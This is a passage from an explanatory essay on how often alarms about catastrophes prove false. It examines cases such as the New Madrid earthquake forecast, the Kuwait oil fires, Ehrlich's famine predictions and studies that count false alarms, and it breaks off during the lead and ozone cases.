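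Polywater did not exist, so Donahoe's alarm was unfounded. Specialists had made the original mistake and *Science* had published it, and Donahoe added a frightening consequence. An alarm that depends on a recent discovery can be no more reliable than the discovery, and contamination is an obvious possibility when a new substance has been produced only in tiny amounts.

### The New Madrid earthquake

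Iben Browning told business audiences that a damaging earthquake might hit in early December 1990 near New Madrid, a small Missouri town on the Mississippi. The hazard was real. Three earthquakes struck the area between December 1811 and February 1812, all above magnitude 8 by later estimates, and earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 and 6.8 followed in 1843 and 1895.

Browning had a doctorate in zoology and was not a seismologist. He advised brokerage firms on climate and sold a newsletter for $225 a year. He never presented his forecast formally to scientists, who had to piece it together from his talks and newsletters. Their reconstruction appears in *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993), a US Geological Survey study. Browning gave a 50% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid on 2 or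 3 December, give or take two days. He also gave roughly even odds for each of two others, in Tokyo and on a fault near San Francisco. According to a supporter who had talked to him, he put the chance of at least one of the three at 87% and was virtually certain of a major earthquake somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north.

Browning thought that an unusually strong tidal pull could trigger a fault that was already close to slipping. The Moon and Sun pull on solid rock as well as on the sea, though they stretch the rock by no more than about a sixteenth of an inch in 20 miles. In the first days of December 1990, a full Moon would nearly coincide with the Moon's closest approach to the Earth.

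Seismologists had been testing this idea since the nineteenth century, with mixed results, and the most careful studies had found no meaningful connection. A working group of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which advises the Geological Survey, then checked Browning's argument using his own method of calculating tides.

- The tidal load would be only 0.6% higher than on 30 December 1982, and 0.7% lower than on 19 December 1964. Neither date had brought a significant earthquake.
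- Between 1988 and 1990 many other tides had come within 10% of the predicted peak, and they had not set off earthquakes either.
- The change in stress was about 0.3 millibars, which is less than ordinary changes in air pressure often cause.
- Browning also blamed a 179-year tidal cycle for the earthquakes of 1811 and 1812, but the cycle peaked between 1812 and 1814, after they had begun.

The group also looked at Browning's record. He claimed to have predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989, but a recording of his talk showed he had said only that there would probably be several earthquakes above magnitude 6 around the world, and maybe a volcano or two. About 110 earthquakes of that size happen every year, or roughly two a week, so his prediction was almost certain to come true. Six days before Mount St Helens erupted, he had also told an audience that it would probably erupt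 within about a week. But by then its side was bulging by two metres a day, and geologists had already warned the public.

The New Madrid earthquake predicted for December did not happen. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December, although about five would be expected by chance in that period.

Browning gave an earthquake at New Madrid a 50% chance, so its failure to occur is, on its own, only weak evidence against him. The outcome counted more heavily against his other claims. If the chance of at least one of the three earthquakes was 87%, as he claimed, all three would fail to appear only about one time in eight, and he had thought it almost impossible that the band of latitude would stay quiet. The best evidence against him was the comparison with earlier tides, which anyone could have made before December. The working group put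 the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake near New Madrid in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000. Browning's figure was thousands of times higher, even allowing for his longer window and smaller earthquake, and the tide did not justify the increase.

Many people took him seriously anyway. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million adding earthquake cover to their policies. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day in the state before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. As many as 40,000 Missouri pupils missed school on 3 December.

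Spence and colleagues attribute much of this to David Stewart, who had a doctorate in geophysics and directed an earthquake centre at a Missouri university. He said Browning's methods deserved serious study, which let reporters describe a debate between scientists. Two newspapers revealed only on 21 October that in the 1970s Stewart had also promoted a psychic's prediction of a huge earthquake in North Carolina. Most seismologists had kept fairly quiet because they didn't want to dignify the forecast with a reply. The evaluation council had at first declined to examine it, as it had with most of the about 300 predictions it had received since 1977. Its report came out on 18 October, after an unrelated magnitude 4.7 tremor had frightened the region.

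The study suggests that people were calmer around Memphis, where the university sent out a rebuttal with its safety leaflets, though it describes this as a subjective impression. Two of its four authors had publicly opposed Browning in 1990, so they weren't neutral. The scare did leave the region better prepared for an earthquake. Seismologists gave about even odds of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake there within 15 to 30 years. That period has passed without one, which is only weak evidence against their estimate.

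### The Kuwait oil fires

The astronomer Carl Sagan had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, which holds that smoke from a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to chill the whole planet. In January 1991, when Iraq was occupying Kuwait and threatening to burn its oil wells, he warned that the smoke might rise high into the atmosphere, spread over southern Asia and ruin harvests there. He was not a meteorologist, but he had published research on this question, so he knew far more about his subject than Browning knew about earthquakes.

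Every step of the mechanism was real. Soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which then rises. If smoke reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, nothing washes it out quickly. It can then travel far and block sunlight for months. Whether the Kuwait smoke would do this depended on how much soot there was, how dark it was, how high it rose and how long it lasted.

The retreating Iraqi army set fire to 610 wells, storage tanks and refineries in February. Between 16 May and 12 June, scientists flew two research aircraft through the smoke to measure it. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reports that they found no smoke above about 6 kilometres, even after it had travelled 1,600 kilometres. The stratosphere in that region starts at about 13 kilometres. Around noon the Sun heated the smoke at a rate of about 25°C a day, which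 made some of it rise, but stable layers of air kept it low.

The fires also gave off only about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, roughly a twentieth of some worst-case predictions, because the oil burned fairly efficiently. The smoke was paler than expected, partly because about 30% of the particles by weight were salt, from salty water that came up with the oil. Cloud droplets formed easily on the particles, and Hobbs and Radke estimate that rain and cloud would have removed most of the particles within days.

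Other observations mostly agree. *Satellite observations of smoke from oil fires in kuwait* (1991) places most of the smoke below 3 to 5 kilometres near the source, with thin veils at 6 to 7 kilometres as far away as Pakistan, slightly higher than the aircraft found it. *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires* (Torres, Bhartia and Larko, 2014) reports that the plume sometimes reached the North Atlantic. So smoke travelled a long way, but too little of it got that far to affect the climate.

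Sagan's description was accurate near the fires. The thickest smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight. Bahrain, about 400 kilometres away, had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4°C below normal. Sagan later acknowledged that little of the smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had been spared.

In 1991 R. D. Small and a group led by K. A. Browning (not the earthquake forecaster) correctly predicted in *Nature* that the fires would be too weak to push the smoke very high. But the overestimate of the soot also appeared in *Nature* that year, so a reader who trusted the specialists would still have had to decide which ones to believe.

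The alarm about harm outside the Gulf was overblown, and firefighting does not explain why the predicted harm did not occur. The fires burned for about ten months in all, and the smoke was already staying low while hundreds of wells were alight.

The Kuwait oil fires do not show that nuclear winter is a false alarm too. Hobbs and Radke found that the fires' combined smoke contained soot equal to 0.3 to 0.6% of the fuel burned, whereas recent nuclear winter calculations had assumed 3 to 10% for burning petroleum. But they expected most oil fires in a nuclear war to resemble burning pools of oil, and two such pools in Kuwait gave 1.6 and 2.8%. They concluded only that the assumed emissions might be too high. Nuclear explosions could also carry smoke higher than the oil fires did.

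### The famines of the 1970s

Paul Ehrlich, a butterfly biologist, made an unusually definite forecast of famine. *The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) opened with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." In the 1971 revision, he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s whatever anyone did. He predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would die in each year of the 1970s, and called that a "mere handful" compared with the deaths that would follow before 2000.

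Ehrlich's argument relied on compound growth. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years. Many poor countries' populations were doubling faster than that, some in little more than 20 years. If a country's population doubles in 25 years, its food supply must also double in that time to keep the amount of food per person the same. Ehrlich believed that food production in poor countries was already falling a little further behind population growth each year, and that this trend would logically end in mass starvation.

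Experts disagreed about Ehrlich's warning, whereas seismologists united against Browning's. The geographer Pierre Desrochers describes Ehrlich's book as merely the latest in a long line of such warnings. Ehrlich praised the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a diplomat, who wrote an earlier one, *Famine 1975!* Even the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, whose new wheats were already raising harvests in India and Pakistan, said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that they had provided only a breathing space. By contrast, the economist Ester Boserup had argued in 1965 that growing populations push farmers to get more out of their land.

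Ehrlich's prediction implied at least 100 million deaths in the 1970s. According to World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, famines killed fewer than 9 million people from 1970 to 2022. That total excludes famines with fewer than 100,000 deaths, and the records are poor. World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) says that estimates for African famines in the 1970s to 1990s often used methods no better than those of a century earlier. But even if all those deaths had occurred in the 1970s, the true toll would have to be eleven times the count for Ehrlich to have been right.

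Ehrlich expected famines to kill at least 10 million people every year. In the late nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, they commonly killed more than 10 million per decade, according to *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, an Our World in Data extract published by Human Progress.

Ehrlich's prediction looks better if we also count people whom hunger killed outside famines, mostly children left too weak to survive disease. Nobody keeps an official count of those deaths. According to Wikipedia's article on *The Population Bomb*, he suggested in 2009 that hunger had killed 200 to 300 million people, or 5 to 7.5 million a year over the four decades since the book appeared. If that is anywhere near right, the toll was appalling, and remembering only that "the famines never came" overlooks most of it. But the yearly average is still below his minimum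 for the 1970s, and he had expected the numbers to climb steeply after that.

He also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The same article reports that the rate fell from 13 deaths per 1,000 people a year in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90, and that food calories per person have risen by 24% while the population has more than doubled.

Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today?* attributes most of the extra food to higher crop yields. But it also says that people often exaggerate the role of food supply in famines, and it credits better health, among other changes, for the fall in deaths. Wars and bad policies have caused many famines, including the deadliest on record, which killed about 30 million people in China between 1959 and 1961. Ehrlich underestimated how much more food farmers would grow, and he was also wrong to treat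 famine as mainly a matter of food per person.

### Whether the warning prevented the famines

Ehrlich defends his book by saying that it prompted people to act. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Ehrlich and Ehrlich wrote that nobody disputes the book's importance in drawing attention to population, and that its basic message had become even more important. If that action prevented the famines he predicted, they belong with ozone depletion as averted harm.

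But the book appeared too late to have prompted the new crops. Borlaug had been breeding wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, and India and Pakistan were planting his varieties widely before it was published. Desrochers adds that the book attracted little attention at first.

Smaller families could not have prevented the famines Ehrlich predicted for the 1970s either. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* (2008) reports that births per mother fell from 6 in 1972 to about 2.9, but that took decades. Most of the people who needed food in the 1970s had already been born. At Ehrlich's growth rate of 2% a year, even stopping all population growth in 1970 would have left only 18% fewer people to feed by 1980, and growth did not stop. Ehrlich himself gave other reasons for the falling birth rate, including schooling and jobs for women, better access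 to contraception and the cost of a large family. His book may have helped win support for programmes in some of these areas, but the benefit would have come in the 1990s and later.

The defence also conflicts with the forecast. Ehrlich had written that hundreds of millions would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He allowed that emergency programmes could save many lives but said they could not stop the death rate from rising, so he can't explain its fall by saying that the programmes worked.

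The defence is stronger for famine warnings as a whole than for this book. Fear of famine was probably one reason foundations and governments paid for crop research in the decades before 1968. Without the new crops, more people would have gone hungry in the 1970s, so the earlier alarms probably helped avert some harm. Ehrlich's forecast was overblown, and it came after much of that work had already succeeded.

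### The bet on metals

People who cite Ehrlich as a failed prophet often mention a bet he lost. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who believed human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, challenged him to choose raw materials he expected to become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. By 1990 the five metals together cost less, adjusted for inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque.

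The bet is weak evidence about famine. It began after the decade of the forecast was over, and it was about the prices of metals, not food. Metal prices over any ten years depend a good deal on recessions and on whether producers restrict supply, so luck played a part. World market prices are also a poor guide to famine, because grain can be cheap in Chicago while people starve in a war zone, or in a village where the harvest has failed and nobody has money.

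The bet has some bearing on an assumption behind both of Ehrlich's forecasts, that a growing population will use up resources faster than people can find more or switch to substitutes. That assumption held up poorly for metals in the 1980s and for food in the 1970s. Famine deaths and harvests are much better evidence about food than the result of the bet.

### The four errors compared

| Alarm | Expected course of events | What the alarmist got wrong | Kind of error |
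|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater, 1969 | A new form of water spreads and converts the rest | The samples were ordinary water with impurities | No such phenomenon |
| New Madrid, 1990 | A strong tide sets off a major earthquake | Equally strong tides had set off nothing | No valid mechanism |
| Kuwait, 1991 | Smoke rises high and harms harvests in Asia | The smoke stayed below about 6 km and probably lasted only days | Wrong quantity |
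| Famine, 1970s | Population outruns food, and at least 100 million people starve | Farmers grew more food, and hunger depended on more than the food supply | Neglected human adaptation |

The polywater and New Madrid alarms were unfounded, and the other two were overblown. They also differ in how early a careful listener could have found the mistake. Anyone could have found Browning's immediately by checking the existing tide tables for 1964 and 1982. Finding the polywater mistake required better chemical analysis, which took a few years. Some specialists had correctly worked out the height of the smoke in Kuwait, but it took aircraft measurements to show which specialists were right. Ehrlich's mistake was probably the hardest to see in advance, because the outcome depended on the decisions of millions of farmers and parents, and even Borlaug did not expect the new crops to keep up with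 population growth for long.

Cases picked to illustrate different errors cannot show how common each error is, or how often alarms turn out to be false.

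## Studies that count many alarms

Measuring how often alarms prove false requires a list of cases that nobody picked to make a point. Two projects have tried to judge every alarm in a long list. Allan Mazur, an American sociologist, reassessed 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 and found 42% of them false. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four as false. The two lists contain very different kinds of case, so the results are less contradictory than they look. Neither project shows how often outsiders are wrong about global catastrophes.

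### Mazur's 31 health warnings

In the 1970s Edward Lawless and his team identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had worried the public. They studied 45 of them in detail, and Lawless published the results in a 1977 book. The team meant the 45 to be representative but followed no strict rules in choosing them. They left out routine accidents, dangers at work and almost everything involving government security.

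Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) returned to 31 of these cases, all of them warnings about health, on subjects ranging from fluoridated water and birth control pills to nuclear weapons tests. He deliberately chose old cases because scientists had learned enough since 1977 to change the verdict on many of them. According to a review of the book in *Resources*, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken.

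Lawless chose the cases before most of the verdicts were clear, so he could not have picked them for being false. This is the design's main strength, and it makes Mazur's 42% the closest thing anyone has to a false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that were false) for public alarms about technology. But there were only 31 cases, so even if they had been a random sample of health warnings, the true share of false ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

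The cases were not a random sample either. Lawless could find only alarms that had reached the news, and a warning that everybody accepted immediately might not have become a controversy. Mazur's publisher quotes a reviewer for *Choice* who pointed out that nobody has made a comparable study of ignored warnings that later proved true. Such a study would add only to the count of misses, but without it nobody can say whether misses or false alarms were more common.

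Mazur mainly wanted to know whether true warnings could be distinguished from false ones at the start. He found two hallmarks, and the clearer one was the warning's source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Since at most 100% of the scientists' warnings can have been true, fewer than half of those from officials and advocates were true.

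His other hallmark was timing, since warnings were more likely to be true if they appeared alone than if the news was already full of other health threats. One possible reason is that anxious journalists and readers pay attention to weaker claims.

The amount of press coverage did not predict whether a warning was true. Warnings that sources or journalists had worked hard to publicise were as likely to be true as the rest. With so few cases, though, he could have detected only a strong relationship. If half the warnings had been hyped and half had not, the share that proved true would have had to differ by about 35 percentage points between the two groups to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

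Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned that DDT and other pesticides were harming wildlife and people, is the awkward case for both hallmarks. Carson had some scientific training, but she was not a researcher at a scientific institution, and Mazur treats her as a journalist and a citizen. Her warning was not isolated either, because readers still remembered a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Someone who had used Mazur's hallmarks in 1962 to decide which warnings to ignore would therefore have ignored hers. Yet she was right about the wildlife, and the controversy over DDT did more than perhaps any other to create the modern environmental movement.

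The project's grant summary, on Grantome, describes a plan to judge the cases and then search them for hallmarks. A search through 31 cases can turn up patterns that are due to chance. Testing the patterns on a new set of warnings would help show whether they are real, but nobody appears to have done this.

The comparison of sources also doesn't separate insiders from outsiders, because Mazur's main result groups government officials, who are usually insiders, with citizen advocates, who are usually outsiders. The result supports trusting ordinary published research over announcements and campaigns, but not trusting officials over their critics.

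### The 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's first volume on neglected warnings, published in 2001, contained only false negatives, real dangers that people had failed to act on. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for such examples. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again in the agency's second volume in 2013.

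They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of their 88 cases came from a handful of books by critics of regulation. More than a quarter appear in one report, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Its stated aim was to show "just how the American public has been manipulated" by activists, regulators and parts of the media.

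Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions:

1. A government authority suspected that an activity was dangerous and took measures to reduce the danger. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted, but a decision to do more research did not.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. They took this phrase from a scale used in climate science, on which it means 67 to 95%.

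For evidence, they looked first to international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then to national agencies, and used individual papers only if neither had published a review. They usually rejected the claim that an alarm was false when expert bodies disagreed. The table shows how many of the 88 cases they put in each category.

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
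| Unresolved | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | There was evidence of a hazard and of people or nature being exposed to it | Radon gas in houses |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised the alarm, but no authority acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | The critics looked at one harm and overlooked another | Second-hand smoke and breast cancer |
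| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Both conditions were met | Saccharin |

The nitrites case illustrates the difference between a trade-off and a false alarm. Nitrites protect meat against the bacterium that causes botulism, but in the body they can form nitrosamines, which are known to cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture kept nitrites legal but required bacon producers to use less of them and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders nitrosamines from forming. Within a year, nearly all bacon had no measurable nitrosamines. The worry was reasonable and the remedy was cheap, although critics had listed the episode among the greatest unfounded scares.

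Some of the other decisions are easier to dispute. Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power among the risks that critics had defined too narrowly, partly because reactors are expensive and produce waste. Their cost may be a good reason not to build reactors, but it doesn't show whether people exaggerated the danger of an accident.

In their table they attribute seven of the 88 cases to Mazur's book, and they accepted none of the seven as a false positive. Part of the disagreement comes from their definition, which excluded Chemical Mace and laundry detergents, for instance, because no authority had regulated them. But they classed mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate as real risks, and they classed the cranberry scare of 1959 as unresolved, though Mazur counts it as false. If mercury and monosodium glutamate were both among Mazur's 13 false alarms, reclassifying them as real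 would lower his share of false alarms from 42% to 35%.

### The four confirmed cases

The 1976 influenza programme, which aimed to vaccinate every American against an epidemic that never came, was the most expensive of the four to go wrong. The federal government spent more than $100 million on it, and state and local agencies about $24 million. Over 4,100 lawsuits followed, most claiming that the vaccine had caused Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, or other illnesses. The government paid $83 million in compensation, and legal and administrative costs probably brought its total bill for the lawsuits to about $100 million.

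The vaccine also harmed people. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. By mid-December the Center for Disease Control had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

Even so, Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what officials knew, and the toll of earlier pandemics supports their view. The 1968 influenza pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion, while the 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 and cost $7 billion. If a vaccine could halve the economic cost of another pandemic like the one in 1968, a programme costing $135 million, the sum President Ford requested, would break even if the chance of a pandemic was about 7%. At the eventual cost of roughly $225 million, the chance would have to be about 12%. Someone who put the chance at 20% could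 therefore defend the programme at either cost while expecting that it would probably prove unnecessary.

The stronger criticism is that officials never properly considered stockpiling the vaccine. At a meeting in March, one member of the advisory committee proposed making it and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. Some accounts say that the Center's director and a few members rejected the idea during a break because they thought the vaccine would take too long to reach people. They had some grounds for this, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had been given before the disease was spreading widely. But a stockpile would have spared most of the people the vaccine harmed, and an open discussion might at least have found a compromise.

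Restricting food irradiation was a different kind of mistake, because the harm came from withholding something useful. In 1963 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed producers to treat canned bacon with radiation to kill bacteria. It withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no further uses until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review concluded in 1981 that food treated with moderate doses was safe. When the FDA reviewed more than 400 animal studies, it found only five good enough to support that conclusion on their own, so the earlier caution was not foolish. Hansen and Tickner limit their verdict to people who eat the food, because they found no equivalent evidence about worker safety.

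Southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, badly damaged the American corn harvest in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected similar losses in 1971 and had farmers plant more corn to make up for them. The alarm was overblown rather than unfounded, since the blight did return but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Two of the four cases were therefore forecasts about natural diseases, and only saccharin and food irradiation were alarms about something people had made. Hansen and Tickner found little else in common among the four, and thought more research beforehand would not have prevented any of them.

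### Why four in 88 is not a false alarm ratio

Four of the 88 cases, or less than 5%, met a strict definition of a false alarm. Every case was on the list because somebody had already called it a false alarm or an overreaction, so the figure measures how often those accusations met the definition. It is a poor result for the critics, who had mixed up real dangers with false ones. But it is weak evidence about alarms in general, and it doesn't show that 95% of them are right, because the list omits warnings that everyone agrees were correct and false alarms that no critic wrote about.

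The definition also excludes alarms that officials rejected, such as the scare over the MMR vaccine. The 1998 paper that started it relied partly on parents' or doctors' recollections that the first signs of autism had appeared within two weeks of vaccination. Doctors give the vaccine at about the age when these signs often become noticeable, so some children will show them soon afterwards by coincidence. Several large studies later compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children or looked at whole populations, and found no link. In 2004 ten of the paper's authors withdrew their support for its interpretation, and *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010.

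The alarm was unfounded, and it did harm because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Yet it is not a false positive under Hansen and Tickner's definition, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The better officials are at rejecting unfounded alarms, the fewer such alarms this method will find. The scare also began with medical researchers publishing in a leading journal, which shows the limits of Mazur's best hallmark.

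People can keep believing a false alarm after officials reject it. Scientific American's *‘Staggering’ number of people believe unproven claims about vaccines* describes a survey of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries, in which between 25% and 32% believed each of several unsupported health claims, including that the risks of childhood vaccination outweigh the benefits. The survey does not show how much of this belief comes from the MMR scare, but a study that counts only regulations would leave out all the damage such beliefs do.

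The unresolved cases make an even larger difference. If we count only the 28 real risks and the four false positives, 12.5% of the alarms were false. If the 11 unregulated alarms were all false too, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35%. If the 32 unresolved hazards also proved harmless, it would be 47 out of 75, or 63%. That last figure is certainly too high, because the unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, and some of the unresolved hazards may prove real. But a hazard that scientists thought 60% likely to be harmless would also have counted as unresolved, so many of the 32 could turn out to be false alarms.

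The category of real risks may be too large as well. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but argued that Hansen and his colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, he said they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proven causes. He concluded that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false positives. Hansen and his colleagues published a reply, and in the 2013 chapter Hansen and Tickner remained confident that genuine false positives are rare.

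They write that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", but they made no matching list of false negatives. The agency's case studies of neglected warnings show that false negatives happen and can do great harm, but not how many there are.

Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest another reason why regulators make so few unnecessary rules. Agencies act slowly, courts review their decisions, and companies challenge them, so weak alarms seldom lead to regulation. If that is right, the small number of false positives mostly reflects how regulators filter alarms, and the alarms that reach them could still often be false.

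For the same reason, the study gives no error rate for outsiders. Its definition counts only actions by official bodies as confirmed cases.

### A count that found every alarm false

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, made a third count that deals more directly with catastrophes. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, Green asks how people should respond to a prediction about what will happen in a hundred years. He and Armstrong answered by looking at how similar alarms had turned out. They collected 71 possible comparisons from the literature and from experts, and kept the 26 that involved a forecast of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the environment, had support from experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action.

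*Research on forecasting for the manmade global warming alarm* (2011) reports that none of the 26 forecasts proved correct, that 25 of the alarms involved calls for government intervention, and that governments imposed regulations in 23 cases.

A false alarm ratio of 100% should arouse suspicion. The ozone warning arguably met all three criteria, and it was right. Either Green and Armstrong's search missed this obvious true alarm, or they included it and judged it false. They had also decided in advance that the alarm about global warming came from "an anti-scientific political movement", and then looked for movements that resembled it, so they would mostly find other alarms they considered false.

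The verdicts on individual cases are no more secure. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011), an opinion piece about the study, lists mercury in fish and electromagnetic fields among the 26 false alarms. Hansen and Tickner class mercury in fish and global warming itself as real risks, and electromagnetic fields as unresolved. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) liked the idea of comparing an alarm with similar past ones but found Green and Armstrong's execution "disturbingly flawed".

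Their list doesn't help with outsiders in any case, because an alarm needed the support of experts to get onto it.

### The missing count

The share of false alarms was 5% in Hansen and Tickner's count, 42% in Mazur's and 100% in Green and Armstrong's. The share was higher the more hostile the authors were to precaution, though this doesn't prove bias. Hansen and Tickner defend the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before the evidence is conclusive. They name Mazur among the critics who argue that the principle holds back new technology. Green and Armstrong were campaigning against climate policy.

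Mazur's figure is the most useful of the three, because Lawless had no stake in which alarms would prove false and the list contained many true alarms as well as many false ones. But the figure covers only health hazards that were in the news between 1948 and 1971. Such hazards are fairly common, and researchers can usually find out eventually whether one is real by following people who were exposed. Global catastrophes are much rarer, and that alone would raise the share of false alarms.

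As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a newer systematic count of this kind, or any count of outsiders' alarms about global catastrophe. To make one, researchers would have to search old newspapers, books and letters for every such alarm in a given period, including the forgotten ones, and record who raised each before deciding whether it was right. Until someone does this, any percentage given for how many of these alarms are false is a guess.

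## How false alarms differed from warnings that proved right

Even without a reliable count of false alarms, someone judging a new alarm could look for hallmarks, meaning features more common among true alarms than false ones. Mazur proposed two hallmarks for health scares, the warning's source and its timing. Other possible hallmarks need to be tested against both false alarms and warnings that proved right. Outsiders were right about lead and the ozone layer, for example, and one was half right about mad cow disease.

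### Lead in petrol

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in a meteorite. To measure such small amounts, he had to keep lead from dust, chemicals and containers out of his samples. He then turned to the oceans, according to *Clair Cameron Patterson*, a memoir by his former fellow student Tilton (1998). In 1962 he and Tsaihwa Chow calculated that people were releasing about eighty times as much lead each year as was settling on the sea floor.

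In 1965 Patterson published a warning about what this meant for people. Most experts believed that industry had at most roughly doubled the natural level of lead in the environment. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount in their bodies. According to Caltech's *Lead*, an article from that October, their blood averaged 0.25 parts per million of lead, and the recognised threshold for poisoning was 0.5 to 0.8. He had no uncontaminated people to measure, so he inferred the natural level from metals with similar chemistry, such as barium and calcium. He also suggested ways to measure it directly, such as testing frozen mammoths or ancient bones.

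Patterson's main opponent was Robert Kehoe, the most influential American authority on lead poisoning and medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive used in petrol. The lead industry had built Kehoe's laboratory and paid for most of his research, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998). Kehoe refereed Patterson's paper and, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998), recommended publishing it so that readers could see Patterson's faults.

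A letter that Kehoe sent to the journal in September 1965, now in the archive ToxicDocs (1965), mocks Patterson for straying into biology. But most of it is about evidence, and Kehoe made three main points:

- Villagers in a part of Mexico without industry had about 0.2 parts per million of lead in their blood, which was within the American range.
- The lead in Americans' blood and urine had not measurably increased in thirty years.
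- He had never seen lead poisoning in an untreated patient whose blood contained less than 0.8 parts per million.

Kehoe's comparison with Mexican villagers was unsound because they cooked on lead-glazed dishes. Kehoe knew this but thought the dishes added very little lead. Lead in the air and chemicals of ordinary laboratories had also inflated many of the measurements experts relied on. By 1998, Needleman reports, the average American child had 3.6 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. That is less than a fifth of what Kehoe found in the villagers, so their level cannot have been an unavoidable minimum.

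New measurements mostly supported Patterson. By 1970 he and his colleagues had found over 100 times as much lead in modern Greenland snow as in snow from before the industrial revolution. They later compared modern people with 1,600-year-old skeletons from Peru and found that lead had increased 700 to 1,200 times, while barium had not changed. (The increase in Antarctic snow was much smaller, and cleaner measurements later reduced it further.)

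Official bodies took longer to accept Patterson's case. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, left him off its 1971 panel on airborne lead, and the panel largely ignored his work. He sat on its next panel, whose 1980 report accepted that city air contained at least 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. But the majority wanted more research on the dangers, so he wrote a 78-page dissent calling for immediate action. By then the government had been reducing lead in petrol for several years.

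Patterson had shown contamination, but not that typical amounts of lead harmed people. He argued that damage would increase gradually with the dose instead of starting at Kehoe's threshold. Confirming this took medical research, including a 1979 study of children by Needleman. Tilton, Needleman and Nriagu all admired Patterson, and the story that he lost two research contracts after refusing money from Ethyl comes from his own letter to Needleman. This doesn't affect the measurements of lead in snow and bone.

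### The ozone layer

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, also came from another field. Rowland had trained in the chemistry of radioactive atoms. Molina knew very little about atmospheric chemistry when he began the project, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. Mario José Molina*.

They studied chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs seemed harmless because they hardly react with anything. But for the same reason they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

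Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a free oxygen atom. The chlorine can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands.

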